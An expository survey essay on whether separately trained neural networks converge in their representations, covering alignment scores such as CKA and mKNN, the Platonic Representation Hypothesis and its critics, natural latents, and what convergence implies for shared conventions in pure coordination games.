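# Convergent representations across neural networks and their bearing on shared conventions

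## Representations, conventions and the question that joins them

Convergent representations are similarities in how separately trained neural networks encode the same inputs. Two networks can differ in design, training data and even the kind of input they take (pictures for one, text for the other) and still place the same things close together or far apart. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this similarity grows with capability because all networks approach one statistical model of reality.

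A convention is a solution to a coordination problem that people follow because others do, even though another solution would have worked as well. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, but everyone on a given road should use the same side. If neural networks come to represent the world in similar ways, they might also arrive at the same conventions without interacting. Whether they would depends on what the networks share and what kind of choice they face.

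### Comparing two representations

When a network processes an input, its units take on numerical values. The values at a chosen layer form a vector, which is the network's representation of the input. Comparing two networks' vectors number by number doesn't work, because the same feature can end up in different units even when two networks of the same design are trained separately. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) instead measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, then compares the two tables of similarities. Such a table is called a kernel. Its entry for inputs i and j is usually the inner product of their vectors, which is found by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Representational alignment is the degree to which two networks' kernels agree over the same inputs.

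A toy case with four inputs and two units per network shows why this works.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| dog | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) |
| car | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (1, 2) |
| truck | (−1, −2) | (2, −1) | (−1, −2) |

A and B have no vector in common. But the similarity of cat and dog is 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 in network A and (−1)×(−2) + 2×1 = 4 in network B, and the other entries match as well. Both networks have this kernel:

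| | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 5 | 4 | −5 | −4 |
| dog | 4 | 5 | −4 | −5 |
| car | −5 | −4 | 5 | 4 |
| truck | −4 | −5 | 4 | 5 |

B's vectors are simply A's after a quarter turn, and a rotation changes every coordinate while leaving all lengths and angles alone.

Two alignment scores recur in the literature. The mutual nearest neighbours score, or mKNN, starts from each input's k nearest neighbours in each network. If Sᵢ is the set of neighbours of input i in one network and Tᵢ the set in the other, then over n inputs

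mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |Sᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / k,

the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and about a thousand inputs, a setting in which randomly drawn neighbour sets would overlap by about one per cent.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every entry of both kernels at once. One first centres each kernel, which removes the effect of the average vector, and then computes

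CKA = ⟨K′, L′⟩ / (‖K′‖ ‖L′‖),

where K′ and L′ are the centred kernels, ⟨K′, L′⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖K′‖ is the square root of the sum of K′'s squared entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives the geometric reading: CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred kernels, and runs from 0 to 1.

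Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score that ignores rotation and uniform rescaling, as CKA does, but they argued against ignoring every invertible linear change. A score that ignores all such changes is the same for practically any two layers with at least as many units as there are test inputs, so it can't distinguish between networks. The choice between CKA and mKNN depends more on the purpose of the comparison. CKA counts distant pairs as well as close ones. Huh and colleagues thought this too strict for their question, since the exact similarity of unrelated things (an orange and Bill Gates, in their example) may not matter much. mKNN compares only which inputs are close to each other, so two networks can agree well on neighbourhoods but poorly on the overall layout.

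In the toy case A and B score 1 on both measures. Network C has the same four vectors as network A, but with those of dog and car swapped. Cat's nearest neighbour is now car, mKNN with k = 1 falls from 1 to 0, and CKA falls from 1 to about 0.01. The cloud of points is the same, but the swap changes which point goes with which input, and that information comes from the experimenter. Both scores compare inputs that somebody has already paired. For two vision networks, the pair is the same photograph shown to both. When Huh and colleagues compared vision with language, it was a Wikipedia image and its caption. Two strangers trying to settle on the same option have nobody to do this pairing for them.

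### Games that pay only for a match

In a pure coordination game, players are rewarded only for choosing the same option, and they do not care which one it is. In the simplest example, from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), you and a partner each name "heads" or "tails" without communicating, and both win a prize if your answers match. With n options, the payoff is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) proves that when neither player has a special role, a player who ignores the names of the options can only choose uniformly at random, so the players match with probability 1/n.

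People do better than chance at giving the same answer when choosing heads or tails. In Schelling's informal sample, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. Ballestero and colleagues call the probability that two independent choosers give the same answer the agreement rate. For two people drawn from Schelling's sample, it is about 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for coin-flipping.

Payoffs cannot help because the game is symmetric. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of its options or signals that leaves every payoff unchanged. For example, swapping the names "heads" and "tails" for both players leaves the game exactly as it was. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, extended the idea to games that unfold over time, where the relabelling must also preserve what each player observes and how the situation changes after each move. One of their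 examples is a robot in a room with its goal at the centre. Turning the room upside down and exchanging the commands "up" and "down" leaves the task unchanged.

The choices people settle on in such games can become conventions. Most later writers start from David Lewis's analysis in *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes it as arguably the received view. In Lewis's sense, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to, everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes, and everyone wants general conformity so long as nearly all the others conform. There must also be an incompatible regularity that everyone would have wanted to keep to had nearly all the others kept to it. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and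 so on.

The clause about a rival makes conventions arbitrary. As Quine wrote in his foreword to Lewis's book, the syllable "big" could have meant "small" for all we care. Some philosophers take arbitrariness to come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reports that Cailin O'Connor measures it by how likely each solution was to emerge. By that standard, a code that nine groups in ten would arrive at unaided is less conventional than one that emerges half the time. According to the same entry, Ruth Millikan thinks of a convention as a pattern that people copy largely because it is a precedent, and infers that a convention is unlikely to arise independently in separate populations. Loosening a stuck jar lid in hot water, by contrast, can arise anywhere because it works. If networks that had no contact with each other regularly arrived at the same "arbitrary"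 solution, Millikan's view would give us reason to suspect either that the solution had merits of its own or that the networks had copied from a common source.

Lewis's convention sustains itself once established, because each driver has seen others drive on the right and expects them to continue. Coordination is harder in a first encounter, when the players have no shared precedent. For this case Schelling introduced the focal point, an option that players settle on without communicating because it stands out to all of them. When he asked people how they would meet a stranger in New York City with no place agreed, more than half chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. An option is salient if it stands out to a given chooser, so it can be salient to one player and still fail as a focal point. The effect therefore depends on who the players are, as Schelling recognized. People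 lost on a circular plain might all walk to the centre, but on an irregular one only someone trained in mathematics would think of the centre of gravity, and they would need a partner with the same training. Schelling's respondents were probably mostly from New Haven, Connecticut, which he thought might explain the popularity of Grand Central.

Machine-learning researchers meet the same problem when they train programs to cooperate. In self-play a program plays with a copy of itself, and in cross-play it plays with an independently developed partner. Suppose J is the average reward that a pair earns. Then a program's self-play score is J for the pair it trained as, while Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two trained pairs, π and ρ, as

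XP(π, ρ) = ½ [J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂)],

the average over the two ways of seating one player from each pair. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the difference with robot drivers. Each training run teaches its own robots to swerve left, or its own robots to swerve right. Within a run they always pass safely; across runs they crash half the time. Counting a safe pass as 1, self-play is 1 and cross-play is 0.5, and the gap between the two scores exposes the arbitrary convention. A small gap is harder to interpret, because a game with only one good solution would produce it too.

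In practice, it is hard to decide how independent the partner has to be. Most studies run one team's code several times from different random starting points and treat the resulting systems as independent partners. Wolski and colleagues tested this shortcut by varying the details of the code, keeping eleven versions of a single training method that played one cooperative game competently. Partners from the same version averaged 4.89 points and partners from different versions 4.85, which is no meaningful difference. This supports the shortcut for that method in that game, but provides little evidence about systems that different companies have trained on different data.

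### From similar representations to the same choice

The argument from convergence to shared conventions has three steps:

1. Capable networks converge in how they represent the world.
2. What they share makes the same options stand out to each of them.
3. What stands out settles what they choose.

If all three hold, independently developed systems should coordinate at their first meeting, even where the payoffs give them no help.

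Huh and colleagues argue only for the first of the three steps, convergence, which their critics dispute. The critics hold that only some of the structure converges, perhaps the neighbourhoods but not the overall layout, or that part of the measured similarity is an artefact of how it is scored. If the networks share less structure, there is less basis for one option to stand out to all of them.

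A different group of sceptics can grant perfect convergence and still reject step 2, because a shared structure gives no basis for choosing between options that a symmetry of that structure exchanges. For example, swapping cat with car and dog with truck leaves every entry of the toy kernel unchanged. Two networks with this identical kernel therefore have no basis in it for picking out the cat rather than the car.

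Those who think shared salience can determine which option players choose defend the last two steps. They point out that human players break ties between options with equal payoffs, and explaining this requires much less than step 1. Shared examples and associations would be enough, whether or not they amount to a model of reality. The conclusion therefore depends only partly on the argument for it, since two language models might both answer "heads" because both learned from text in which "heads" comes first.

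Step 3 is also disputed. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected to Lewis that noticing that an option stands out is not in itself a reason to choose it, because one cannot assume that the others will choose it. A similar problem arises in engineering, because alignment scores describe how a network arranges its inputs, and two networks with the same arrangement could still turn it into different actions.

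### Three kinds of choice

People often extend evidence about one kind of coordination problem to another, where it may not apply. At least three kinds need separate treatment.

Some choices are between options with meaningful names, such as heads or tails, cities, or numbers. The payoffs are symmetric, but "heads" and "tails" have different histories of use, and a network that has learned from human text will represent them differently. Shared salience can guide choices of this kind the most.

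In other choices the options differ only by a symmetry, as with a row of identical levers or the two directions in a mirrored room. No name or other visible feature sets one option apart in a way that both players can use. A small change in presentation can move a game from one category to the other. If each lever has a number painted on it and both players see the same numbers, the numbers serve as names. So in any experiment it matters a good deal whether the players saw the same labels.

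Lewis's example of how a signal gets its meaning is the sexton who watches for British troops and hangs lanterns in a belfry for Paul Revere. He hangs none if the troops are staying home, one if they are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea. The two men must share a whole code. Three situations and three signals allow six codes that work perfectly. If each man picked one of the six at random, they would have the same code one time in six, though Revere would still read any given signal correctly one time in three. The six codes are not equally natural, however. Even within a single code, strangers might guess from resemblance that no lanterns means no attack, but they would have to learn that one means land and two means sea, since the reverse would work just as well.

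## The case that capable networks converge on one model of the world

A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing it are different kinds of data, but both come from the same scene. Huh and colleagues treat images, text and all other data as projections of a single underlying reality, like the shadows on the cave wall in Plato's allegory. A network that predicts its data well must have captured some of the structure that produced them. Networks that learn from different projections should therefore develop similar representations, and the similarity should grow as the networks get larger and learn from more data and more tasks.

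Huh and colleagues first stated the hypothesis in 2024, but part of the idea was older. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) contrasted two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every well-performing network has its own incompatible internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, successful networks learn roughly the same representation. Huh and colleagues accept the second scenario and add that what the networks share is a statistical model of the events that generate the data. That is a much stronger claim, since networks could also resemble each other for more ordinary reasons, such as similar designs or overlapping training data.

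### Stitched networks and shared neurons

Early evidence came from stitching, a technique that joins layers from different networks. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) connected the front layers of one image classifier to the back layers of another through a small trainable layer that could only recombine features linearly. The back layers came from an object-recognition network that mislabelled 43 per cent of test images on its own. The hybrid did equally well when a network trained on scenes supplied the first layer, but its error rose to 65 per cent when that network supplied all five convolutional layers. Without a connecting layer, the error of such hybrids exceeded 99 per cent. The two networks had evidently learned much the same early features in different coordinates, while their later layers were more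 specific to the task.

Bansal and colleagues used a connecting layer to stitch together networks of the same design, one trained on labelled images and the other on unlabelled ones. The hybrids lost at most about five percentage points of accuracy. Hybrids with an untrained front half did far worse, so the connecting layer wasn't simply learning the task.

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, did not need a trained connecting layer. They chose reference inputs, called anchors, and described every other input by its similarity to each anchor. In one test, they used 300 words as anchors to compare two collections of English word vectors trained on different text. Using these similarities, the closest match in the other collection was the same word for most of about 20,000 words, whereas the raw coordinates gave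 almost no correct matches. Someone still has to pair the anchors, just as someone has to pair the inputs for an alignment score.

A stricter test is whether individual units recur across networks. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid and colleagues, 2023) looked for units in different vision models that respond to the same parts of the same images, and kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's closest matches. A follow-up, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), counted such pairs in language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A network with ten times the neurons would thus have three to five times as many shared ones, and they would make up a smaller fraction of the total. Dravid,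 Bahri and colleagues suggest that the most useful features get a neuron to themselves, while each network mixes the rest in its own way. If so, larger networks have more features in common, but also more that each network represents differently.

### The two experiments of 2024

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and training images. They measured how well each model's features transferred to 19 classification tasks, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80 per cent of the best score among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and computed the mKNN score within each group, using a thousand photographs of scenes from Places-365. Models that solved more tasks were more alike. The weak models differed from the strong ones and also from each other.

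However, these groups differed in more than competence. Most of the 78 models were small networks of one basic design, and many of those had been trained on artificial images. The models that transferred well may have resembled each other partly because they had been trained on natural photographs.

The second experiment avoids that problem because it compares models that learned from pictures with models that learned from text. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to the vision models and the captions to three families of language model (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, all now several generations old). They then measured how far the two kinds of model agreed on which items were neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models, and the relationship was close to linear. Agreement was highest with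 CLIP, a vision model trained on images paired with text, and it dropped when CLIP was trained further on image classification alone. Language models that agreed more with the vision models also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

The highest score was about 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two of the ten items nearest a picture in the vision model are also among the ten nearest its caption in the language model. The agreement is well above chance but far from the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. Their procedure also took the best score over all pairs of layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes calibration work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that picking layers this way can inflate similarity, although the trend in neighbour-based scores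 remained after correction.

### Three pressures toward the same solution

Why should training push networks together at all? Huh and colleagues propose three pressures.

The first comes from having many tasks. Each task rules out the representations that cannot support it, so fewer representations are adequate for a hundred tasks than for ten. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text amounts to a very large number of tasks, because the text may be a recipe, a proof or a weather report.

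The second is capacity. If an objective has a best representation, a small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks will settle on different approximations. Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to be able to express the best representation. This would make networks with different objectives converge only if those objectives share roughly the same optimum.

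The third pressure is a bias toward simplicity. Deep networks tend to find simple fits even when nothing in the training explicitly rewards simplicity, and Huh and colleagues suppose that this bias gets stronger with size. The bias matters because a larger network also has more ways of fitting the same data, so capacity alone could just as well make networks diverge. If many solutions fit but only a few are simple, large networks should end up with one of those few.

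Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the first pressure in a miniature world whose true structure is known, the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Park trained small language models on geometric questions about the cities, such as the distance between two of them or whether two line segments cross. The models received only code numbers for the cities and the answers, never the coordinates. Models that learned a single task arranged the cities differently, and even two runs on the same task could differ substantially. Models that learned two or three tasks were much more alike, with an average CKA of about 0.85 in the middle layers, even when the models compared had no task in common. The single-task models were accurate at their own tasks, so the convergence came from the variety of tasks and not from greater skill.

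This is good evidence that the mechanism can work. But Park's networks all had the same architecture, and their tasks were all questions about the same map. The hypothesis asserts that the tasks real networks face also have a single "map" behind them, and Park's results don't show whether they do.

### An idealized world where the convergence is exact

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for what the shared representation might be. They imagine a world of discrete events that occur in sequence. A learner has access only to observations of these events, such as pictures or words. It learns by distinguishing pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn independently. This is contrastive learning, which many image and text encoders use in some form.

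Let P(a, b) be the probability that a randomly chosen real pair consists of a and b, and let P(a) and P(b) be how often each occurs overall. If a fraction p of the training pairs are real, then by Bayes' rule the odds that a given pair is real are

p P(a, b) / [(1 − p) P(a) P(b)].

The learner's score for a pair is the inner product of the two vectors, and training pushes this score toward the logarithm of the odds. At the optimum,

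⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c,

where c = log [p / (1 − p)] is the same for all pairs. The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of a and b. It is positive if the two occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative if they occur together less often. The learner's kernel is therefore a table of PMI values plus a constant.

Suppose there are three kinds of event: lightning, thunder and birdsong. The table below counts 100 pairs of nearby moments, with the event at the first moment in the rows and the event at the second in the columns.

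| | lightning | thunder | birdsong |
|---|---|---|---|
| lightning | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| thunder | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| birdsong | 4 | 4 | 72 |

Lightning fills 10 per cent of moments, and so does thunder. If they were unrelated, lightning followed by thunder would turn up in 10% × 10% = 1 pair out of 100. It turns up in 2, twice the chance rate, so with logarithms to base 2 the PMI is 1. Lightning followed by birdsong should turn up in 8 pairs by chance but turns up in only 4, which gives a PMI of −1. The full table is:

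| | lightning | thunder | birdsong |
|---|---|---|---|
| lightning | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| thunder | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| birdsong | −1 | −1 | 0.17 |

Suppose one learner sees pictures of these events and another sees words for them. If each event has exactly one picture and one word, and no two events share either, then counting pairs of pictures gives the same table as counting pairs of words. Both learners arrive at the same PMI values, and their kernels can differ only by a constant. The same holds for sound or any other kind of observation that corresponds one-to-one with the events. In this world, convergence across kinds of data is a theorem, given enough data, successful training and a technical condition on the probabilities that ensures vectors with the required inner products exist.

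The argument depends heavily on the one-to-one assumption. If the language has a single word, "storm", for both lightning and thunder, the text learner counts 12 storm–storm pairs where chance predicts 4, and its PMI for that pair is about 1.6. It has to treat lightning and thunder as identical, while the picture learner gives them a similarity of 1 and gives lightning a similarity of 2 with itself. The PMI between storm and birdsong is still −1, so the text learner keeps the coarse structure but loses the finer distinction.

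The derivation also applies only to contrastive learners, whereas most large language models learn by predicting the next word. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that such models pick up co-occurrence relations too. A PMI table records only which pairs of events go together, which is much less than a full account of how the world works. Huh and colleagues present it as one concrete candidate for the shared representation and allow that other assumptions would lead to other candidates.

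They tested the idea on real data about colour. They counted which colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, computed the PMI values and found the three-dimensional layout that fitted them best. They also fitted layouts to the distances that two text models assign to 20 colour words. The image and text layouts both roughly matched a standard map of how similar colours look to people. This is striking because the text models had never processed an image. But the plots were compared after being rotated and rescaled for the best fit, and colour is an unusually favourable case because its structure has so few dimensions.

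### Where its proposers expect it to fail

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that some information exists in only one medium. No description fully conveys what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no image easily expresses a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest a more careful version of the hypothesis, in which two networks can align only as far as their inputs share information. In a small test that supports this, they gave language models longer and more detailed captions of the same images, and alignment with the vision models rose.

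*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also predicts that narrow systems will be exceptions. A program that only predicts protein structures and one that only keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and for a single purpose a shortcut can be better than a faithful model. The paper reports less convergence in robotics. It also grants that some of the similarity may come from the people who build the networks, who often aim for human-like performance and favour designs that suit the available hardware. The result depends on the measure too, since first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind.

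### Evidence from molecules, simulated worlds and steering

Later work looked for convergence beyond photographs and captions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some of these read a molecule as a string of characters and others as atoms in three-dimensional space. The better a model predicted the energy of a material, the more closely its representation resembled that of the best model. On small molecules, the representations of some string-based and atom-based models were more alike than those of language and vision models are.

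In the same study, nearly all the models collapsed onto a similar, low-information representation when given structures very unlike their training data. By measures of overall layout, they were more alike on these structures than on familiar ones. High alignment can therefore arise because models fail in the same way as well as because they represent the world accurately, so a claim of convergence needs evidence that the models perform well on the inputs in question.

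Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied world models, which predict how an environment will change in response to an action. They trained predictors for five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze or pushing an object. Each predictor received its images through a different fixed vision encoder. Early in training, the predictors were usually less alike than their encoders, but their similarity often rose again later, so the later agreement did not come only from the encoders. In the maze, a hybrid made from the front half of one predictor and the back half of another reached the goal in 90 per cent of trials.

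But the convergence had limits. The predictor that used an older convolutional encoder, ResNet, never came close to the others. In a harder environment with a wall, hybrids whose front half came from one of the weaker predictors almost always failed, although that predictor succeeded more than half the time on its own. Similarity also did not keep rising with longer training. The ResNet result is a problem for the simplicity argument in particular, because it suggests that what counts as a simple solution may depend on the form of a network's input.

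Most of these studies compare how networks arrange their inputs. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how internal states affect the output. For each word, they computed the direction inside a network that most increases its tendency to produce that word. Across 23 language models from five families, the layout of these directions agreed with an average CKA of 0.78 in the late layers, compared with almost zero when they shuffled the words. They then fitted a rotation between two networks on some words and used it to map the directions for other words from one network to the other. When they added the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only model to the image features of a vision–language model, the vision–language model reported an elephant in a photograph of a dog. The method also worked on image classifiers never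 trained on text, so joint training on pictures and captions can't be the whole explanation.

This is the closest the literature on convergence comes to linking representation with behaviour, but it does not show that networks would make the same choices. The experimenters chose the answer "elephant", and the networks shared only the set of directions that would produce each answer. The agreement also stopped rising with size at around a billion parameters, which fits poorly with the idea that networks keep converging as they grow.

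In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest that if networks converge, they share a sparse list of each object's attributes, such as a lemon being yellow, sour and a fruit. On this account, each network weights the attributes differently and adds some error where its data were thin. Using a tool that rewrites a network's vectors as combinations of a few features, they found that these features often agreed across networks better than the original vectors did. They also found that language models and text encoders agree more about common words than rare ones, as expected if errors shrink with more examples. Networks would then also agree less about an obscure village custom than about a familiar object like a lemon.

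Brains also learn from the world, so they offer another comparison. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and read them as broadly supporting convergence, because larger language models usually predict brain activity better. The results they describe are more mixed. One study found that the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed after a comparison with untrained networks of the same dimensions, and another found near-maximal agreement with brain activity in models trained on only 100 million words.

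None of this settles the philosophical part of the hypothesis. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts a realist reading, on which networks agree because they approximate the same reality, with a pragmatist one, on which they agree because they need to draw the same distinctions to perform well. Both readings predict convergence among networks with similar jobs, but they make different predictions for capable networks whose goals call for different distinctions. Huh and colleagues concede a fair amount to the pragmatist reading on this point when they make an exception for narrow systems.

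### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, a closely related idea developed separately, holds that a wide variety of minds in the same environment will come to use roughly the same concepts, because the environment makes certain summaries useful. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turn part of this into a theorem about when one agent can be sure its concepts translate into another's.

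Take two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell call Alice's variable a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know the variable, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

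Temperature is their standard example. Two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so it can be measured in either one. Apart from the temperature, the molecules in one region are unrelated to those in the other.

The theorem assumes that Bob's variable satisfies mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her variable is a function of his, whichever explanation he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Being a natural latent is sufficient because anything that can be recovered from each observation alone is information the observations share, and all the information they share has to pass through Bob's variable. It is necessary because Bob might use X₁ itself as his explanation, and Alice's variable can then be a function of his only if it can be recovered from X₁ alone. The same goes for X₂. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result.

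The natural latents theorem is more specific than the Platonic hypothesis, since it identifies which concepts must carry over and leaves the others free to differ. It is also more limited, because natural latents do not always exist, the agents must already agree in their predictions, and the theorem doesn't show that trained networks use such variables. Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues as part of the evidence that concepts converge in practice.

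### Knowing a convention and following it

An established convention is a good candidate for a natural latent. You can tell which side of the road people drive on by watching any one street, and watching a second adds little. The idealized derivation also applies to conventions, because events include what people do. A model of which events occur together will therefore associate Britain with driving on the left and France with driving on the right. If capable networks converge on such a model, they will share many facts about human conventions, including conventions that could just as well have been different.

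But knowing a convention is different from adopting it. A French driver who knows that the British drive on the left still keeps to the right in Lyon. Two networks with the same complete model of the world's traffic would both represent each country's rule. If they controlled two cars that met on an unmarked track in no particular country, the model would not determine which rule to use. A model of past events also cannot contain a convention that nobody has yet established.

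Even when a network contains the relevant fact and the fact is unambiguous, it needs some rule for turning that fact into an answer. Suppose two networks both contain information about how Schelling's respondents divided between heads and tails. If each always gives the more common answer, they always match. If each answers at random in the same proportions as the respondents, they match about 75 per cent of the time, as two of his respondents would. If each ignores the survey and flips a fair coin, they match half the time, even though they have the same information about what people do as in the other two cases.

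## The case that only part of their structure converges

Two networks that have nothing in common can still get a high alignment score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) traced this to network width and depth, whose effects on the score get stronger as networks grow. Since larger networks are usually also more capable, alignment could appear to rise with capability even if the networks had learned nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues proposed a correction, but others soon disputed what convergence remains after it is applied. By late 2026 the debate was more about which part of the networks' structure converges than about whether they converge at all.

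### How size inflates a score

Wider layers, meaning those with more units, tend to get higher CKA scores even when they are unrelated. Suppose two layers of d units each respond to n inputs with pure noise. Each unit in one layer will correlate slightly with each unit in the other by chance. CKA in effect adds up the squares of these correlations, so positive and negative ones don't cancel, and wider layers contribute more of them. If all the units vary independently, the expected CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers of 100 units each would score about 0.09, and two of 1,000 units each would score about 0.5. This baseline is lower in real networks, where many units vary together, but some of the networks in the original vision–language comparison have eight times as many units in a layer as there were inputs.

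Depth affects the reported similarity because nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. With more pairs, the best score will tend to be higher by chance alone.

### Correcting a score by shuffling

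An alignment score is evidence of shared structure only if it depends on which image goes with which caption. The correction, known as calibration, therefore breaks that pairing on purpose:

1. Score every pair of layers with each image matched to its own caption, and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image goes with a random one. Using the same shuffle in every layer, score all the layer pairs again and keep the highest.
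3. Repeat step 2 a few hundred times.
4. Add s to the list of shuffled scores and find the threshold τ that only the top 5 per cent of the list exceed.
5. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

Shuffling leaves each network's width, depth and internal arrangement unchanged, so a shuffled score measures how much similarity those produce on their own. With a threshold of 0.4, a raw CKA of 0.5 shrinks to 0.17 after correction. Step 2 has to repeat the search for the best layers, because Gröger and colleagues found that correcting each layer pair separately and then picking the best still inflates the result.

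For mKNN, the chance level is easy to work out. Take an image and its ten nearest neighbours among the other 1,023. If the captions are unrelated to the images, each of those ten has a 10 in 1,023 chance of also being among the ten nearest in the language model. The expected score is therefore

k/(n − 1) = 10/1,023 ≈ 0.01,

whatever the width of the networks. The highest raw score in the original experiment, 0.16, is about sixteen times that. Choosing the best layers raises the baseline, but by a rough calculation only to about 0.014 for several hundred layer pairs, which would leave a calibrated score of about 0.15. Chance therefore explains very little of the 0.16.

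Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and within model families, corrected CKA no longer rose systematically with size. The correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. A variant of CKA that counts only close pairs showed no alignment after the correction, so the models' representations matched in which items were neighbours but not in how close those neighbours were.

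Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, which implies it but is a stronger claim.

### Which items are near, and how near

mKNN and CKA differ both in scale and in whether exact distances count. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separates the two differences in a two-by-two comparison:

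| | Which items are linked | Whether the distances also match |
|---|---|---|
| Local | mKNN | mKNN, with less credit for a shared neighbour at a different distance |
| Global | overlap of spanning trees | the same overlap, with less credit for a shared link of a different length |

The algorithm for building a minimum spanning tree starts with every item on its own and links the two closest. It then keeps adding the shortest link that joins two separate groups until everything is connected. A tree over n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these that appear in both networks' trees. In the toy kernel of the cat, dog, car and truck, the tree links cat to dog, car to truck, and one animal to one vehicle.

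On the same 204 pairs, calibrated tree overlap rose with capability much as mKNN did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. Requiring distances to match lowered both the local and global scores. A moderate standard, which gives a link whose length differs by 10 per cent a little over a third of full credit, reduced the local score to 39 per cent of its original value and the global score to 35 per cent. A standard ten times stricter reduced both to about 6 per cent. The scores also rose less steeply with capability, which is more informative because a stricter standard is bound to lower the scores themselves. Models of video and text followed the same pattern.

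The claim about global relations is weaker than it appears. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links make up two of the three in the toy case. In the paper's vision–language data, they made up about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared, so tree overlap mostly repeats what a nearest-neighbour score already measures. The remaining links, which bridge separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these matches increase with model size.

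The disagreement about distances holds up better, because vision and language models differ even on which pairs are further apart. The mismatch would be fairly superficial if two networks ranked all distances identically and one simply stretched the long ones. Shi and colleagues tested for this by fitting an increasing curve from one network's distances to the other's. The best curve explained only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than a straight line did.

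### Agreement on broad categories

Ten neighbours out of about a thousand items are the nearest 1 per cent, which is not very local. In so small a collection, the item nearest to a photograph of a car may just be some other vehicle, and it will be the nearest for both a vision model and a language model because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how, in a larger collection, the two models can have different nearest neighbours that are both good matches. The vision model's is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car.

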